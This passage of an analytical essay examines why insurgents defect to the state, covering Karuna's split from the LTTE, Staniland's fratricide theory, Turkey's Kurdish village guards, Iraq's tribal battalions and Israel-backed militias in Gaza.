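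Karuna said that the leadership had discriminated against the east. No easterner headed any of the LTTE's 32 departments, and only two sat on its 15-man central committee. Yet by Jeyaraj's count, 4,543 eastern fighters had died in the war, 2,302 of them in battles in the north. The complaint drew on an old division among Tamils. Richards notes that the north had historically been more autonomous, while the Sinhala kingdoms before 1505 had absorbed the eastern Tamils more fully.

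In early 2007, Human Rights Watch considered Karuna's real reasons unclear. It reported another explanation, that he and Pottu Amman were competing to be the second most powerful man in the LTTE.

Karuna asked to become a separate party to the ceasefire, which would have bound his forces to its terms and given him a seat at any further peace talks. At this point he had still not gone over to the government. The LTTE refused his request and demanded that his group disarm as a "Tamil paramilitary group", the ceasefire's term for groups such as the EPDP. It had also dismissed him almost at once. ORF's *LTTE* (2004), an Indian think tank's commentary published a week after the news conference, already calls him the "sacked commander".

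Karuna may have taken up to 5,700 fighters with him, a little under a third of the LTTE's effective force. Jeyaraj puts the LTTE's total strength at about 25,000, of whom some 7,000 could no longer fight because of age or injury. About 7,500 of the remaining 18,000, or 42 percent, came from Batticaloa and Ampara, but Karuna cannot have led the estimated 1,800 of them who were serving in the north. Human Rights Watch says only that his force numbered several thousand. Jeyaraj does not explain where his figures come from, and Richards warns that much of the writing on the LTTE is partisan or incomplete, so the figures are best treated as informed estimates.

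### The Good Friday attack

On 25 March the LTTE announced that it would remove Karuna and that anyone who stood in the way was a traitor. A squad of gunmen began to target people close to him.

Prabhakaran relied on easterners to crush the revolt. They knew the terrain, and if northern fighters had killed eastern ones, the whole region might have turned against the LTTE. Sending eastern fighters also made them prove their loyalty. Jeyaraj later estimated that 85 to 90 percent of the attackers came from Batticaloa (*Karuna loses Eastern battle but Prabhakaran loses Eelam war*, Daily Mirror, 2024).

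The attack began before dawn on Good Friday, 9 April. One party crossed the Verugal river, saying it wanted to surrender. Some of its members had trained the young fighters guarding the other bank. The fighters welcomed their former teachers, who then shot them. Other units came by sea, including about 50 boats under Karuna's former deputy. By evening at least 500 of Karuna's fighters had surrendered.

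Nobody knows how many died. Human Rights Watch's *LTTE Split and Release of Children*, which draws on interviews from August 2004, reports that the two factions acknowledged ten deaths and the military acknowledged 33, while some villagers had seen as many as 50 bodies. Jeyaraj writes that hundreds of eastern fighters died over the six weeks of the revolt.

Many of the fighters on Karuna's side were children, and their parents came to the camps in large numbers to get them back. Some brought civilian clothes and wigs to smuggle their daughters out. Guards fired shots to frighten the parents off. In one village, more than a thousand people confronted members of both factions and asked, "You say you are Tamil leaders so why are you killing Tamil people?"

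This put Karuna in an awkward position, because he had justified his revolt by objecting to the needless deaths of easterners. His supplies were also uncertain, and it had become clear that neither the Sri Lankan army nor the Norwegians would stop the LTTE. By 11 April he had accepted a deal through mediators. He would disband his forces, hand their weapons to the LTTE, leave the country and stay out of politics. The LTTE would let him go and would not punish his followers.

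Karuna sent home between 3,500 and 4,000 fighters. The last 400 or so, all girls, thought he was testing their loyalty and refused to leave until he set off grenades to scare them away. Most of the fighters who had followed him out of the LTTE therefore left the war, at least temporarily. Scholars of defection would call them deserters, and only a minority became ethnic defectors.

### How the army got its Tigers

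Karuna drove to a suburb of Colombo, the capital, with about 20 associates and some of their relatives. A family friend who was a member of parliament went with him. The LTTE expected him to continue abroad, but it soon abandoned the deal because it believed he had killed one of his prisoners, a senior intelligence officer called Neelan, on 12 April, the day after agreeing to release them. Jeyaraj suspects that the LTTE may have been planning to take revenge anyway.

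Many of Karuna's senior deputies wanted to rejoin the LTTE and went to the Vanni with guarantees of safety, but the LTTE killed them. It also killed Karuna's brother, shot several of his aides at a safe house near Colombo, and hunted down eastern fighters who had tried to stay neutral. Hundreds of the remaining fighters then took refuge in army camps in the east. Military intelligence protected them at first and later turned them into a force against the LTTE.

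Sivanesathurai Chandrakanthan, known as Pillayan, was among those who changed their minds during these months. He had hoped to reconcile with the LTTE, but the killings persuaded him that the eastern dissidents needed their own organisation. They founded one in 2004, with Karuna as leader and Pillayan as his deputy. Its first name meant "Tamil Eelam People's Liberation Tigers". They later removed "Eelam", making it the Thamil Makkal Viduthalai Puligal (TMVP), though most people called it the Karuna group. Karuna stayed in Colombo and then in Nepal and India, while Pillayan led the fighting from the jungle.

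To prevent double defection, the Kadyrovtsy had to threaten the families of people who had switched sides. The Sri Lankan army had less need to do this because the LTTE was known to punish defectors who returned.

### What the split did to the LTTE and to the east

The LTTE won the battle in April 2004 but never fully recovered the east. According to Human Rights Watch, it lost several thousand fighters, its control or influence in significant parts of the region, and a major source of recruits because of the split. This visible weakness may also have encouraged the army to think it could win. Full-scale fighting resumed in July 2006, and the TMVP helped the army retake the east over the following year. Jeyaraj thinks the split ultimately led to the LTTE's destruction in 2009.

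Other writers give Karuna less credit. The German journalist Peer Bruch wrote in *Ein Tiger bei der Armee* in 2007 that Karuna somewhat exaggerated his own importance, though Bruch also compared him with Akhmat Kadyrov, another guerrilla leader for whom changing sides had opened up a political career. Daniel Alphonsus, in the *Colombo Telegraph*, lists the split as one factor alongside foreign bans on the LTTE, a navy that could operate far out at sea and the army's long-range patrols. Only hundreds of Karuna's people took shelter with the army in 2004, so the government probably gained more from the thousands who stopped fighting for the LTTE than from those who started fighting against it. Those who did join could still be very useful, because they knew the LTTE's members and methods.

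Civilians in the east suffered heavily from this alliance. As an LTTE commander, Karuna had been notorious for recruiting children and sometimes abducting them. He became popular for a while in April 2004 when he let about 2,000 child soldiers go home. By 2006 his new group was abducting boys and young men from villages in government territory and making them fight. That November Allan Rock, a Canadian politician whom the United Nations had sent to investigate, reported credible evidence that some government troops had helped. The LTTE was also still recruiting children, so a family in Batticaloa could lose sons to both groups.

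The group also killed, extorted money and made people disappear. *The Tamil Makkal Viduthalai Pulikal (TMVP) and Karuna factions*, a review by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada (2012), cites Amnesty International's report that both wings of the TMVP helped the security forces run unofficial detention centres, and Freedom House's finding that TMVP members could arrest and interrogate people at will before handing them to the police. *When the Strong Weaponise the Weak* divides the irregular forces that governments use against guerrillas into self-defence militias, made up mostly of ordinary civilians, and death squads, usually made up of turned rebels or violent criminals. The TMVP was closer to a death squad, although it had a party office and contested elections.

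### Fratricidal flipping

Staniland developed his theory from the war in Iraq. After the American invasion of 2003, Sunni Arab insurgents fought US troops and the new Shia-led government, often alongside the jihadist group al-Qaeda in Iraq. That group tried to dominate the other insurgents and the Sunni tribes, and it killed sheikhs and fighters who resisted. From 2006 a growing number of tribes and insurgent groups allied with the Americans they had recently been attacking. By 2008 the United States was paying roughly 100,000 men, most of them Sunni and many of them former insurgents, to guard their own districts against al-Qaeda.

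The theory starts from an ordinary situation, in which several rebel factions claim the same cause and compete over politics, money or prestige. As long as they aren't killing each other, the weaker faction can merge with the stronger one, keep its distance or give up the war. This changes when one faction begins to kill the other's members. In a post for Good Authority, a political science website, Staniland calls this a possible "point of no return". The survivors are frightened and angry, and have good reason to doubt any promise from their attackers. They are too weak to fight both their rivals and the army, and if they go home their rivals can find them there. The army takes them in because it has enough guns to protect them and wants what they know.

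On this account, the government matters mostly at the end. Staniland describes two other routes to defection in which it does more. It can offer political concessions that satisfy a moderate faction, or it can exploit rivalries through bribery, blackmail and misinformation without conceding anything. Both can happen alongside fratricide. But Staniland doubts that governments are good at either, because they seldom understand the quarrels inside an insurgency and may not be able to tell who the moderates are until after someone has made a deal. He advised the Americans in Afghanistan to wait for insurgents to start fighting each other and then offer guns, money and protection.

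If the theory is right, factions should defect after other rebels launch deadly attacks on them. Factions that other rebels have not attacked should mostly stay in the rebellion, whatever the government offers. A faction's ideology should be a poor predictor of whether it defects.

The first generation of Tamil groups fits these predictions fairly well. TELO, the EPRLF and PLOTE all suffered or fled LTTE violence, and members of all three later worked with the army. The LTTE left EROS alone in 1986, and in 1990 the EROS leader took many of his members into the LTTE. All four groups had fought for Eelam, so a difference in final goals would not explain why they later took different sides.

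Fratricide may explain why the Tamil groups needed outside help, but it does not explain whose help they took. The LTTE attacked TELO in 1986, yet the groups did not ally with the Sri Lankan army until about four years later, after the Indians had left. Rebels driven out by their rivals need a protector, but it does not have to be the government they rebelled against, and these groups preferred India while it was available.

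Staniland's other test was Kashmir, the Muslim-majority region where an armed revolt against Indian rule began in the late 1980s. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front (JKLF) wanted independence, while Hizbul Mujahideen, which had Pakistan's support, wanted Kashmir to join Pakistan. Hizbul Mujahideen killed members of the JKLF and of smaller groups. In the mid-1990s some militants from the smaller groups defected to the Indian security forces. Staniland writes in his post that people still speak of these defectors "with a shudder". The best-known defector, a former folk singer called Kuka Parray, led a militia that hunted Hizbul Mujahideen's fighters and supporters and became feared for its abuses. Parray won a seat in the state assembly in 1996, and militants killed him in 2003.

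In 1994 the JKLF's main faction in Indian Kashmir gave up armed struggle but kept campaigning for independence. It did not join India, even though it had suffered badly from Hizbul Mujahideen's attacks and disagreed with it about the purpose of the revolt. This supports Staniland's view that ideological disagreement does little to drive defection. It also suggests that factions that suffer fratricide often have options other than defecting. The JKLF was famous and had a public following, so its leaders could perhaps survive as politicians where an obscure commander could not.

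Staniland compared Sri Lanka and Kashmir, drawing on a good deal of fieldwork, and concluded that fratricide was the main trigger for defection and that government policy was secondary. He found that deep ideological disagreements mattered surprisingly little.

### Why Karuna joined the army

Karuna left the LTTE on 3 March 2004 and began to work with the army some time after 12 April. These two decisions need different explanations.

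Fratricide cannot have caused the first decision, because the LTTE had not yet attacked Karuna's forces. Fear of it may have contributed. If he thought that Pottu Amman would have him killed in the Vanni, refusing to board the helicopter was self-defence. But he and Pottu Amman were rivals, so he may also have refused out of ambition, and the known facts do not show which motive he acted on. Ambition is a poor explanation for everyone else, because few of the teenagers on the Verugal river could have hoped to gain much from Karuna's promotion.

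Regional grievance is a better explanation. It gave Karuna a justification that his fighters and their families could accept, and he already had an army because the LTTE had raised and stationed its eastern units locally. But the north had dominated the LTTE for years without provoking a revolt. After 2002 the leadership began to interfere with Karuna's control of the east, which fits the timing much better than the lack of easterners on the central committee. Not all of the east joined his revolt, either. Most of the men who defeated him were easterners, but Prabhakaran had given them little choice, so their part in the attack is weak evidence of what they thought.

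None of this explains why a Tamil nationalist who wanted his own seat at the peace talks ended up fighting for the Sinhalese-led government. The order of events strongly supports Staniland's theory. Karuna revolted, the LTTE attacked, and he disbanded his forces and fled. The LTTE then killed those who surrendered, and the survivors moved into the army's camps only after that. Pillayan's change of mind is especially good evidence, because he wanted to make peace with the LTTE until it began to kill his friends. Ordinary fighters with no prospect of high office faced the same danger, so the theory also covers followers whom the explanation from ambition leaves out.

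The strongest rival explanation is that the government secretly arranged the defection. Alphonsus counts it among the achievements of the governments of the time, and the army chief, Lionel Balagalle, admitted links with Karuna while the defence secretary denied any contact. It is unclear when those links began. If an officer promised Karuna protection before 3 March, the government helped cause the split, and Staniland's account needs serious revision.

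The government's behaviour makes this less likely. Before the parliamentary election of 2 April, Outlook India observed that neither President Chandrika Kumaratunga nor Prime Minister Ranil Wickremesinghe wanted to appear to support Karuna. A week after the election the army let the LTTE destroy his force, although it would have had reason to protect a valuable recruit. The obvious rewards, a seat in parliament and a ministry, came four or five years later. They may help explain why he stayed with the government, but they are unlikely to have brought him to the army camps in 2004. The Sri Lankan government seems mostly to have exploited a revolt it had not planned, whereas Turkey and Iraq armed Kurds as a deliberate strategy.

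The camps were indispensable, even if "secondary", because without them many of Karuna's remaining followers would probably have died and there would have been no defector militia. The theory also starts after the split had begun, since the LTTE attacked because Karuna had already revolted. Someone trying in 2003 to predict the split would have learned more from the quarrel over who controlled the east than from counting rebels killed by other rebels.

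### What became of the defectors

The TMVP entered politics before the war ended. In 2008 it ran in the eastern provincial elections as part of President Mahinda Rajapaksa's alliance and helped it win 20 of the 37 seats. Pillayan became the province's chief minister. By then he had replaced Karuna as head of the TMVP in an internal coup. Jeyaraj says the intelligence services assisted the coup because they found Pillayan easier to work with. Karuna had not wanted Pillayan to be chief minister, and after Karuna entered parliament that October, their followers began to kill each other, even though both factions were on the government's side.

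In March 2009 Karuna left the TMVP for the president's party with between 1,750 and 3,000 followers and became minister of national integration. Two months later the army killed Prabhakaran and brought Karuna to identify the body. In June, 640 members of the two factions applied to join the army, which had accepted 180 of them by the end of the month. Others joined the police or the intelligence service, and some lived by extortion. Observers whom the Canadian refugee board interviewed in early 2012 disagreed about whether Karuna's followers were still armed.

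Karuna still appealed to Tamil pride after serving in a Sinhalese-led government. In 2020 he ran for parliament for a Tamil party. When a local politician called him deadlier than the coronavirus, he agreed, saying that the virus had killed only 11 people in Sri Lanka while his side had killed 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers in one night at Elephant Pass, a famous LTTE victory. Detectives questioned him for seven hours about the remark.

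Britain imposed a travel ban and an asset freeze on Karuna on 24 March 2025, and similar measures on three former Sri Lankan military commanders. In its *Designation Details* (2025), the UK government holds him responsible for unlawful killings and torture by forces under his command, both in the LTTE and, after he changed sides, in the Karuna group.

Sri Lankan investigators have also become more interested in the defectors. In December 2024 they questioned Karuna about the vice chancellor of Eastern University, who disappeared in 2006 after an abduction. Jaffna Monitor's *Karuna Amman Questioned for More Than Four Hours in Abduction Inquiry* (2026) reports that they questioned him again on 5 October 2026 but did not reveal which abduction they were investigating. It mentions no charges against him.

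Pillayan is in much more trouble. Police arrested him in April 2025 in an investigation into an abduction and disappearance. In June 2026 they named him as a suspect in three shootings that killed five people in the east in 2008 (Tamil Guardian, *Pillayan named as suspect in five 2008 Eastern Province killings*), and they allege that he was the mastermind. He called the accusations fake (Tamil Guardian, *Pillayan remanded until 13 July, dismisses allegations as 'false'*, 2026). Police are holding him under the Prevention of Terrorism Act, and the court has repeatedly extended his detention, most recently until 15 September (Lanka Newspapers, *Former State Minister Pillayan Remanded Further Until September 15*, 2026).

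## Turkey and Iraq: Kurds armed by the state against Kurdish rebels

Turkey and Iraq sought out Kurds to arm, whereas the Sri Lankan government mostly took in fighters whom the LTTE had already driven out. Over several decades, Turkey and Iraq each enlisted tens of thousands of Kurds, many of whom had never rebelled.

The Kurds live mainly in adjoining parts of Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria and have no state of their own. Iraqi Kurds revolted in 1961. In Turkey, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), led by Abdullah Öcalan, began a guerrilla war in August 1984, first for an independent Kurdistan and later for self-rule.

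### Turkey's village guards

In March 1985 Turkey's parliament amended the Village Law so that the state could pay villagers to fight the PKK. The state classed these village guards as temporary public employees and had them work closely with the gendarmerie, the rural military police. Nearly all of them were Kurds. *Arming Civilians for Counter-terrorism* counts only 300 exceptions, migrants from Kyrgyzstan who had settled in Van province. By 1993, when the violence peaked, the state had added a second class of unpaid "voluntary" guards, and the system had spread to 22 provinces.

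In much of the south-east, the army recruited through tribal chiefs. A chief who agreed brought his men in as a group and often handled their pay, which gave him more control over them. Some chiefs had their own reasons to agree. When Tahir Adıyaman, head of the Jirki tribe, began to supply guards, the authorities still wanted him over the killing of gendarmes in the 1970s. The Bucak tribe had a feud with the PKK, which had tried to kill one of the tribe's leading landowners in 1979. The tribe's later chief, Sedat Bucak, commanded a large force of guards and sat in parliament.

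Ordinary guards gained much less. During an earlier peace process, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that paid guards earned about 820 lira (£295) a month, with limited health care and no social security. Still, the wage was regular in a region where the war had ruined much of the farming and herding, and one guard said, "We need to feed our families, too."

Villagers also had reason to fear the army. *Kurds who became 'village guards' and fought PKK rebels in Turkey* (Geerdink, 2014) reports that tens of thousands of Kurds accepted rifles from the state, often under heavy pressure. Soldiers tended to treat villages that refused as PKK supporters. The Militias Guidebook, a reference work on irregular forces, adds that village guards sometimes drove people from their homes for refusing to join.

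The PKK also threatened these villagers. A CORI research report for the UN refugee agency (2011) describes how it killed guards and their families to deter others from enlisting. In June 1987 it attacked Pınarcık, a village in Mardin province that had guards, and killed about 30 people, many of them children. It also reportedly hanged some guards and stuffed their mouths with banknotes. This was in-group policing, in which a group punishes its own members for helping outsiders, and it sometimes drove people to join the guards instead. Al-Monitor's *Turkey rethinks Kurdish paramilitary* (2013) reports that a guard called Ahmet enlisted as his uncle's replacement, and carried his uncle's gun, after the PKK killed his uncle in a 1992 ambush on a civilian minibus in Şırnak.

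Geerdink put the number of guards at about 80,000 in 2014. Dawn gave a similar figure of 50,000 paid guards and half as many unpaid ones. Common estimates of the PKK's strength at its height in the 1990s are 10,000 to 15,000 full-time guerrillas, some of whom came from Syria, Iraq or Iran. The state therefore had roughly five or more armed Kurds for each PKK fighter. This ratio somewhat overstates the state's advantage, because it leaves out the PKK's many part-time helpers and counts guards who only watched their own village. The 80,000 guards were less than one percent of Turkey's Kurds, but among armed Kurds, defection was much more common than rebellion.

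### What arming the villages did

During the 1990s the Turkish army emptied thousands of Kurdish settlements. Ceren Belge's *Civilian Victimization and the Politics of Information in the Kurdish Conflict* (2016) examines why some villages survived and others did not. It puts the number of displaced villagers at more than a million, compared with around 370,000 in official figures. Belge found "more displacement and coercion against civilians" where there were more village guards, as quoted in the Militias Guidebook.

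This is compatible with the evidence from Chechnya, where sweeps by coethnic units led to fewer insurgent attacks than sweeps by Russian units, because a force can be good at finding rebels and still do terrible harm to civilians. The correlation between guards and emptied villages also may not be causal, since the state presumably wanted the most guards where the PKK was strongest and would have emptied more villages there anyway.

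On a less charitable reading, the guard system took away a village's best defence, which was to keep its loyalties unclear. One tentative hypothesis, based on anecdotal evidence, is that the villages that survived could pass as pro-government to the gendarmes and pro-PKK to the guerrillas, while those that openly committed to one side were evacuated by the army or suffered heavy casualties. A demand for guards made this impossible, because both sides could see whether a village had supplied the men.

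The political scientist Yelena Biberman compared Turkey's pro-government militias with India's and distinguished self-defence militias from death squads. Most village guards belonged to self-defence militias. Turkey also had death squads, whose members included former PKK fighters, known as "confessors", who worked for gendarmerie intelligence. In a passage quoted by Voller, Biberman argues that counterinsurgency depends on "social conditions" as well as on the state's needs in battle. Turkey could raise so many guards so quickly partly because the tribes already existed, their chiefs could deliver men, and those men were willing to fight the tribes' old enemies.

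### Were the guards defectors?

A guard who hunted the PKK in the mountains meets Kalyvas's definition of ethnic defection even if he had never been a rebel. A voluntary guard who accepted a rifle so that soldiers would leave his village alone, and never fired it at anyone, collaborated but did not defect. Nobody knows how many of the 80,000 guards fit each description.

The definition also assumes that a guard identifies with a group whose aspirations he opposes. In Acar's *Village Guards as “In Between” in the Turkish-Kurdish Conflict*, 63 active and retired guards in five eastern provinces describe how they joined and what they experienced. Acar argues that a model of conflict with only two groups leaves out people like them, who stand somewhere between the Turkish state and their Kurdish neighbours. Other Kurds often judged the guards more harshly. One guard told Dawn that they "call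 us donkeys and say that our blood is dirty".

Hamesa Benin, from Silvan, joined the guards in 1994 hoping for some peace and prosperity. Daragahi's *My Son, My Enemy* describes how the war divided his family.

### Iraq's tribal battalions

Iraqi Kurds used the same insult, *jash* (donkey foals), for Kurds who fought for Baghdad. The government called them *fursan* (knights). Abd al-Karim Qassem, Iraq's first republican ruler, recruited a few thousand of them through their tribal leaders to fight the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) and its guerrillas, the peshmerga.

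The Ba'th Party, an Arab nationalist movement that took power in 1968, turned this loose arrangement into a system. It gave the men uniforms, weapons and identity documents, and organised them into what it eventually called National Defence Battalions. Each battalion's commander, called a *mustashar* (adviser), came from the same tribe as his men. The battalions grew to tens of thousands of recruits.

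The regime's thinking is unusually well documented because Coalition and Kurdish forces captured huge quantities of Iraqi party and police files after its defeats in 1991 and 2003. Voller searched the digitised copies for correspondence about the militias, and much of it consists of complaints. Recruits handed their rifles to the peshmerga, or lent them identity cards to get through checkpoints. During the war with Iran in the 1980s, militiamen did not have to serve at the front, so Kurdish army deserters bribed *mustashars* to enrol them. According to a 1984 report, Battalion 38 took no part in offensives and performed only simple defensive tasks in its own tribal area. Another unit was assessed as "unfit to fight the rebels". The regime mostly used the militias to guard warehouses, and had the party's own paramilitaries watch over them. It also sent the militias to raid villages that it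 suspected of sheltering insurgents, where they took part in some of the worst violence against Kurdish civilians.

Voller argues that Baghdad kept such a force for more than twenty years to cause defection as well as to manage it. Baghdad wanted Kurds to fight Kurds, and the militias helped bring this about even when they fought badly.

The best evidence is a memo in which a senior intelligence officer recommended forming a squad in Khalifan, a district of Erbil, because however badly its men fought, creating it would at least start clashes between their tribe and another that was fighting alongside the rebels. Other documents show that intelligence offices kept careful records of tribal feuds. Baghdad wanted each battalion to consist of about 500 men from a single tribe, and the security directorate in Erbil advised that the men should be more loyal to their *mustashar* than to military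 law, even though the regime was trying to remove tribalism from its other institutions. In 1987 officials made one chief's appointment depend on his ability to stay in touch with rebels over whom he had tribal influence, so they apparently expected him to bring some of them over to the government's side.

The regime even changed people's registered ethnicity. The Yazidis speak Kurdish but have their own religion, and many do not consider themselves Kurds. Officials frequently registered them as Arabs, which made them liable for service in the regular army. When many resisted conscription, the government let some join the battalions instead and registered those men as Kurds. A Yazidi in the battalions who did not identify as a Kurd was not an ethnic defector, even though his papers listed him as Kurdish. The fixed-loyalty thesis depends on each side being able to see who belongs to which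 group, but here the state assigned people to groups according to which force needed men.

Voller found a similar policy in southern Sudan during the first civil war, from 1955 to 1972. The government armed some southern peoples against others it thought favoured the rebels. One official valued the militias because rebels could now see that "people from their own race (jins) are fighting against them".

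### Did the state cause the defection?

Staniland's theory of fratricidal flipping attributes defection to conflict within the rebellion, and Iraqi Kurdish history contains good examples. In 1964 the KDP's leader, Mustafa Barzani, drove out a rival faction led by Ibrahim Ahmad and Jalal Talabani, and two years later the faction was fighting for Baghdad against him. In 1996 Barzani's son Masoud invited Saddam Hussein's army into Erbil to help him defeat Talabani's party, although Saddam's regime had killed tens of thousands of Kurds eight years earlier. Neither group gave up Kurdish nationalism, and in both cases the Kurds were fighting each other before one side allied with Baghdad.

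But a theory about rebel factions does little to explain why the tribal battalions accepted weapons from Baghdad, because a tribe that had never joined the rebellion could not defect from it. Such a tribe was more likely to be in conflict with a neighboring tribe. By arming it, the state could start a process that sustained itself, because the peshmerga then treated the tribe as an enemy and it needed the state's protection.

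After the government and the KDP made peace in 1970, Kurdish nationalists burned the property of men who had served Baghdad and drove them from their villages. The next year a group of chiefs petitioned the government, complaining that their loyalty had made them enemies of Barzani. "We swear that we made a mistake," they wrote. The chiefs were afraid because they had collaborated, and their fear gave them a new reason to continue.

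The files are better evidence of what officials wanted than of why anyone enlisted. An intelligence officer defending a useless militia might well have claimed that it was dividing the enemy, and Voller accepts that the regime may have discovered this benefit only after the militias had existed for some time. The militias did have some military use, because each man guarding a warehouse freed a soldier to fight Iran. Avoiding the Iranian front also gave a young Kurd in 1985 a strong reason to join, whether or not he opposed the peshmerga.

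The Kurdish uprising of March 1991 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that militias make defection permanent. Iraq had just lost the war over Kuwait, and the Kurdish parties had promised the militiamen an amnesty. When the Kurds rose up, much of the militia force joined them, a double defection that came as soon as the state looked weak. After Baghdad withdrew from the Kurdish provinces later that year, the new Kurdish government disbanded the militias and reconciled with their leaders. In Chechnya, the Kadyrovtsy made each recruit kill someone whose family would remember it. Iraq recruited whole tribes and asked much less of many of their members, so they could return to the Kurdish side more easily.

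Voller makes a strong case that Baghdad intended to cause defection, but a weaker one that its policy actually caused it. The two theories are compatible because Staniland explains why organised rebels change sides, while Voller explains how a state can enlist the much larger number of people who were never rebels.

### Why so few Turks joined the PKK

Kalyvas observed that many Kurds fought for Turkey, while ethnic Turks in the PKK were hard to find. If ethnicity mattered little in war, one would expect defection in both directions.

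A few Turks joined the PKK, including Haki Karer and Kemal Pir, two of Öcalan's earliest companions, and Duran Kalkan, who was still among its leaders decades later. All three came out of the Turkish student left of the 1970s, which saw the Kurdish question as part of a wider revolution. Ideology is the natural explanation for why people like them joined, since they gained neither money nor safety by it.

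Turkey's definition of citizenship may also help explain why some Kurds sided with the state. The constitution calls every citizen a Turk, and a Kurd who accepted this could become a general or a minister. The PKK had no comparable offer for Turks. Some Kurds also did not share the PKK's goals. *Kurdish Nationalism and Identity in Turkey* extends the term ethnic defection to voters and examines why election results in Kurdish areas did not follow ethnic lines more closely. Many Kurds voted for parties that opposed Kurdish nationalism, and a guard who voted this way may have had no nationalist convictions to overcome.

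Yet an inclusive ideology cannot have been necessary for recruiting Kurds, because Iraq's Ba'th Party was openly Arab nationalist and still recruited tens of thousands of them.

The imbalance of power between the state and the PKK explains more. Turkey could pay 50,000 salaries, drop charges against a useful chief, and station soldiers near a village that had agreed to help. The PKK could not govern any Turkish town. A Turk in Izmir who sympathised with it would have had to leave home and live in the mountains, while his relatives stayed within reach of the police. The state also needed Kurds to identify guerrillas among their neighbours. The PKK had much less use for Turks, since most of its war took place in Kurdish villages, where they would have stood out.

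Ordinary people felt this power mainly through its effect on their safety. A Kurdish villager faced two armed organisations that each demanded a commitment and might kill him for refusing. Most Turks lived far from the fighting and could ignore it. Very few ever faced the same pressure, so the number of Turks in the PKK is weak evidence of how Turks would have behaved under it.

Syria offers a fairer test, because a Kurdish movement there held territory and had money. From 2015 Kurdish commanders with close ties to the PKK controlled much of the north-east with American support, and many thousands of Arabs enlisted in the force they led, largely to fight the Islamic State. The parallel is imperfect, since the Islamic State had murdered many Arabs and hardly represented an Arab national cause. But Arabs did join a Kurdish-led army to fight other Arabs once it could pay and protect them. The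 Kurdish militiamen of 1991 also suggest that power matters, since they changed sides when the winning side changed between February and March. The asymmetry in Turkey therefore seems to come mostly from the difference in power, with ideology accounting for a few exceptional people and for some of the guards' willingness to serve.

### The guards since May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the PKK announced that it would dissolve itself and end its armed struggle, after a war that had killed tens of thousands of people, according to Global Voices' *PKK announces its decision to lay down arms* (2025). In August 2026 the village guards were still serving alongside the security forces and complaining about minimum-wage pay, poor pensions and the state's refusal to make them civil servants, according to Dalkılıç's *Kırsal Güvenliğin Görünmeyen Gücü* (2026). That June a governing-party member of parliament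 for Şırnak had spoken of their sacrifices at a finance ministry meeting. Haberler's *Köy korucularına 'kır bekçisi' önerisi* (2026) reported a proposal to make them "rural watchmen".

One reason for keeping them is that the PKK has not finished disarming. A law that came into force on 18 August 2026 lets the state postpone investigations, trials and prison sentences, but only after security agencies establish that the PKK has surrendered all its weapons and the National Security Council confirms it (Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye prepares next phase of PKK disarmament*). By the end of October, a politician from the pro-Kurdish DEM Party was warning of a serious blockage. Ankara was waiting for proof of disarmament, while PKK leaders wanted guarantees that they could take part in politics and a change in Öcalan's prison conditions (Kısa Dalga's *Süreçte silahsızlanma ve hukuki güvence düğümü*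 (2026)). The PKK has meanwhile been leaving its bases in northern Iraq. On 23 November, Turkish security sources said it had emptied 14 more shelters in the Hakurk area (Sputnik Türkiye's *Güvenlik kaynakları açıkladı* (2026)).

If disarmament succeeds, the state will have to decide what to do with tens of thousands of armed Kurds whose neighbours may regard them as traitors. Geerdink found that they feared betrayal when the government considered disbanding them during the previous peace process. The precedents in Iraq differ. Kurdish militiamen's houses were burned in 1970, but in 1991 the militiamen changed sides in time and reconciliation followed.

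## Gaza: Palestinian militias backed by Israel

Since 2024 Israel has armed several Palestinian militias in Gaza to fight Hamas. The militias have at most a few thousand members, in a population of more than two million.

Gaza differs from Chechnya, Sri Lanka, Turkey and Iraq, where governments fought rebels among their own citizens. Gazans are not Israeli citizens, and Israel is an occupying power in Gaza. Israel's war with Hamas also resembles a war between states, because Hamas had governed Gaza for 16 years and built something close to an army before it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The conflict is also among Palestinians. In 2007 Hamas took Gaza by force from the Palestinian Authority (PA), which is led by Hamas's rival Fatah and still administers parts of the West Bank. A Palestinian who takes up arms against Hamas, even with ammunition from Israel, may therefore believe he is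 fighting for a different Palestinian government.

### From looting aid to fighting Hamas

Yasser Abu Shabab, a Bedouin from the Tarabin tribe, was in prison in Rafah when the war began and got out soon afterwards. He had served several sentences for drug offences, according to Shiri's *The Gaza Strip Following the Killing of Yasser Abu Shabab*, a study from an Israeli intelligence research centre. By late 2024 he led an armed band in southern Gaza, and other Palestinians accused it of looting aid trucks on Israel's behalf. That November he admitted the looting to the Washington Post, but said his men did not take food, tents or children's supplies. He said that Hamas had "left us with nothing" and that "Israel does not need us".

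Accounts differ on when the band, which called itself the Popular Forces, became a militia. Arab News' *What do we know about the Israeli-backed Palestinian militias* (2026) traces the group to Israel's Rafah offensive of May 2024, while Long War Journal's *Profiles of anti-Hamas militias in the Gaza Strip* dates it to early 2025.

Israel's support became public when an opposition politician, Avigdor Lieberman, said the government was arming "criminals and felons identified with Islamic State". On 5 June 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that Israel had "activated" clans opposed to Hamas, and said this would save soldiers' lives (NPR's *Israel says it's arming clans to fight Hamas in Gaza* (2025)). More groups appeared over the next six months. The ceasefire of October 2025 divided Gaza along what became known as the Yellow Line, with Israeli troops holding more than half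 of the territory. The militias were based on the Israeli side.

Abu Shabab died on 4 December 2025. His militia said he was caught in crossfire while settling a dispute within the Abu Sanima family. The family's elder said its members had killed him, and called the killing a matter of "pride and honor for Palestine". Israeli security sources blamed his own men, who had been quarrelling over money and positions, according to Long War Journal's *Anti-Hamas Popular Forces militia leader killed in Gaza* (2025). Hamas celebrated the death but did not formally claim it. Abu Shabab's deputy, Ghassan al-Dahini, took over the militia.

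The militias became more active after he died. ACLED's *Who are the Israel-backed armed groups fighting Hamas in Gaza?* (2026), published in April by an organisation that records political violence, counted at least five groups. Since the October ceasefire they had been involved in more than 40 violent events, in which nearly 80 people died. Most of these events were clashes with Hamas's security forces, but the militias also assassinated police commanders and abducted and killed civilians whom they accused of collaborating with Hamas. On 1 September militiamen seized a senior Hamas figure deep inside Hamas territory. The Israeli army had to cover their retreat with ground fire and air strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *How are anti-Hamas militias in Gaza operating alongside Israel?*

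### How many joined, and who they were

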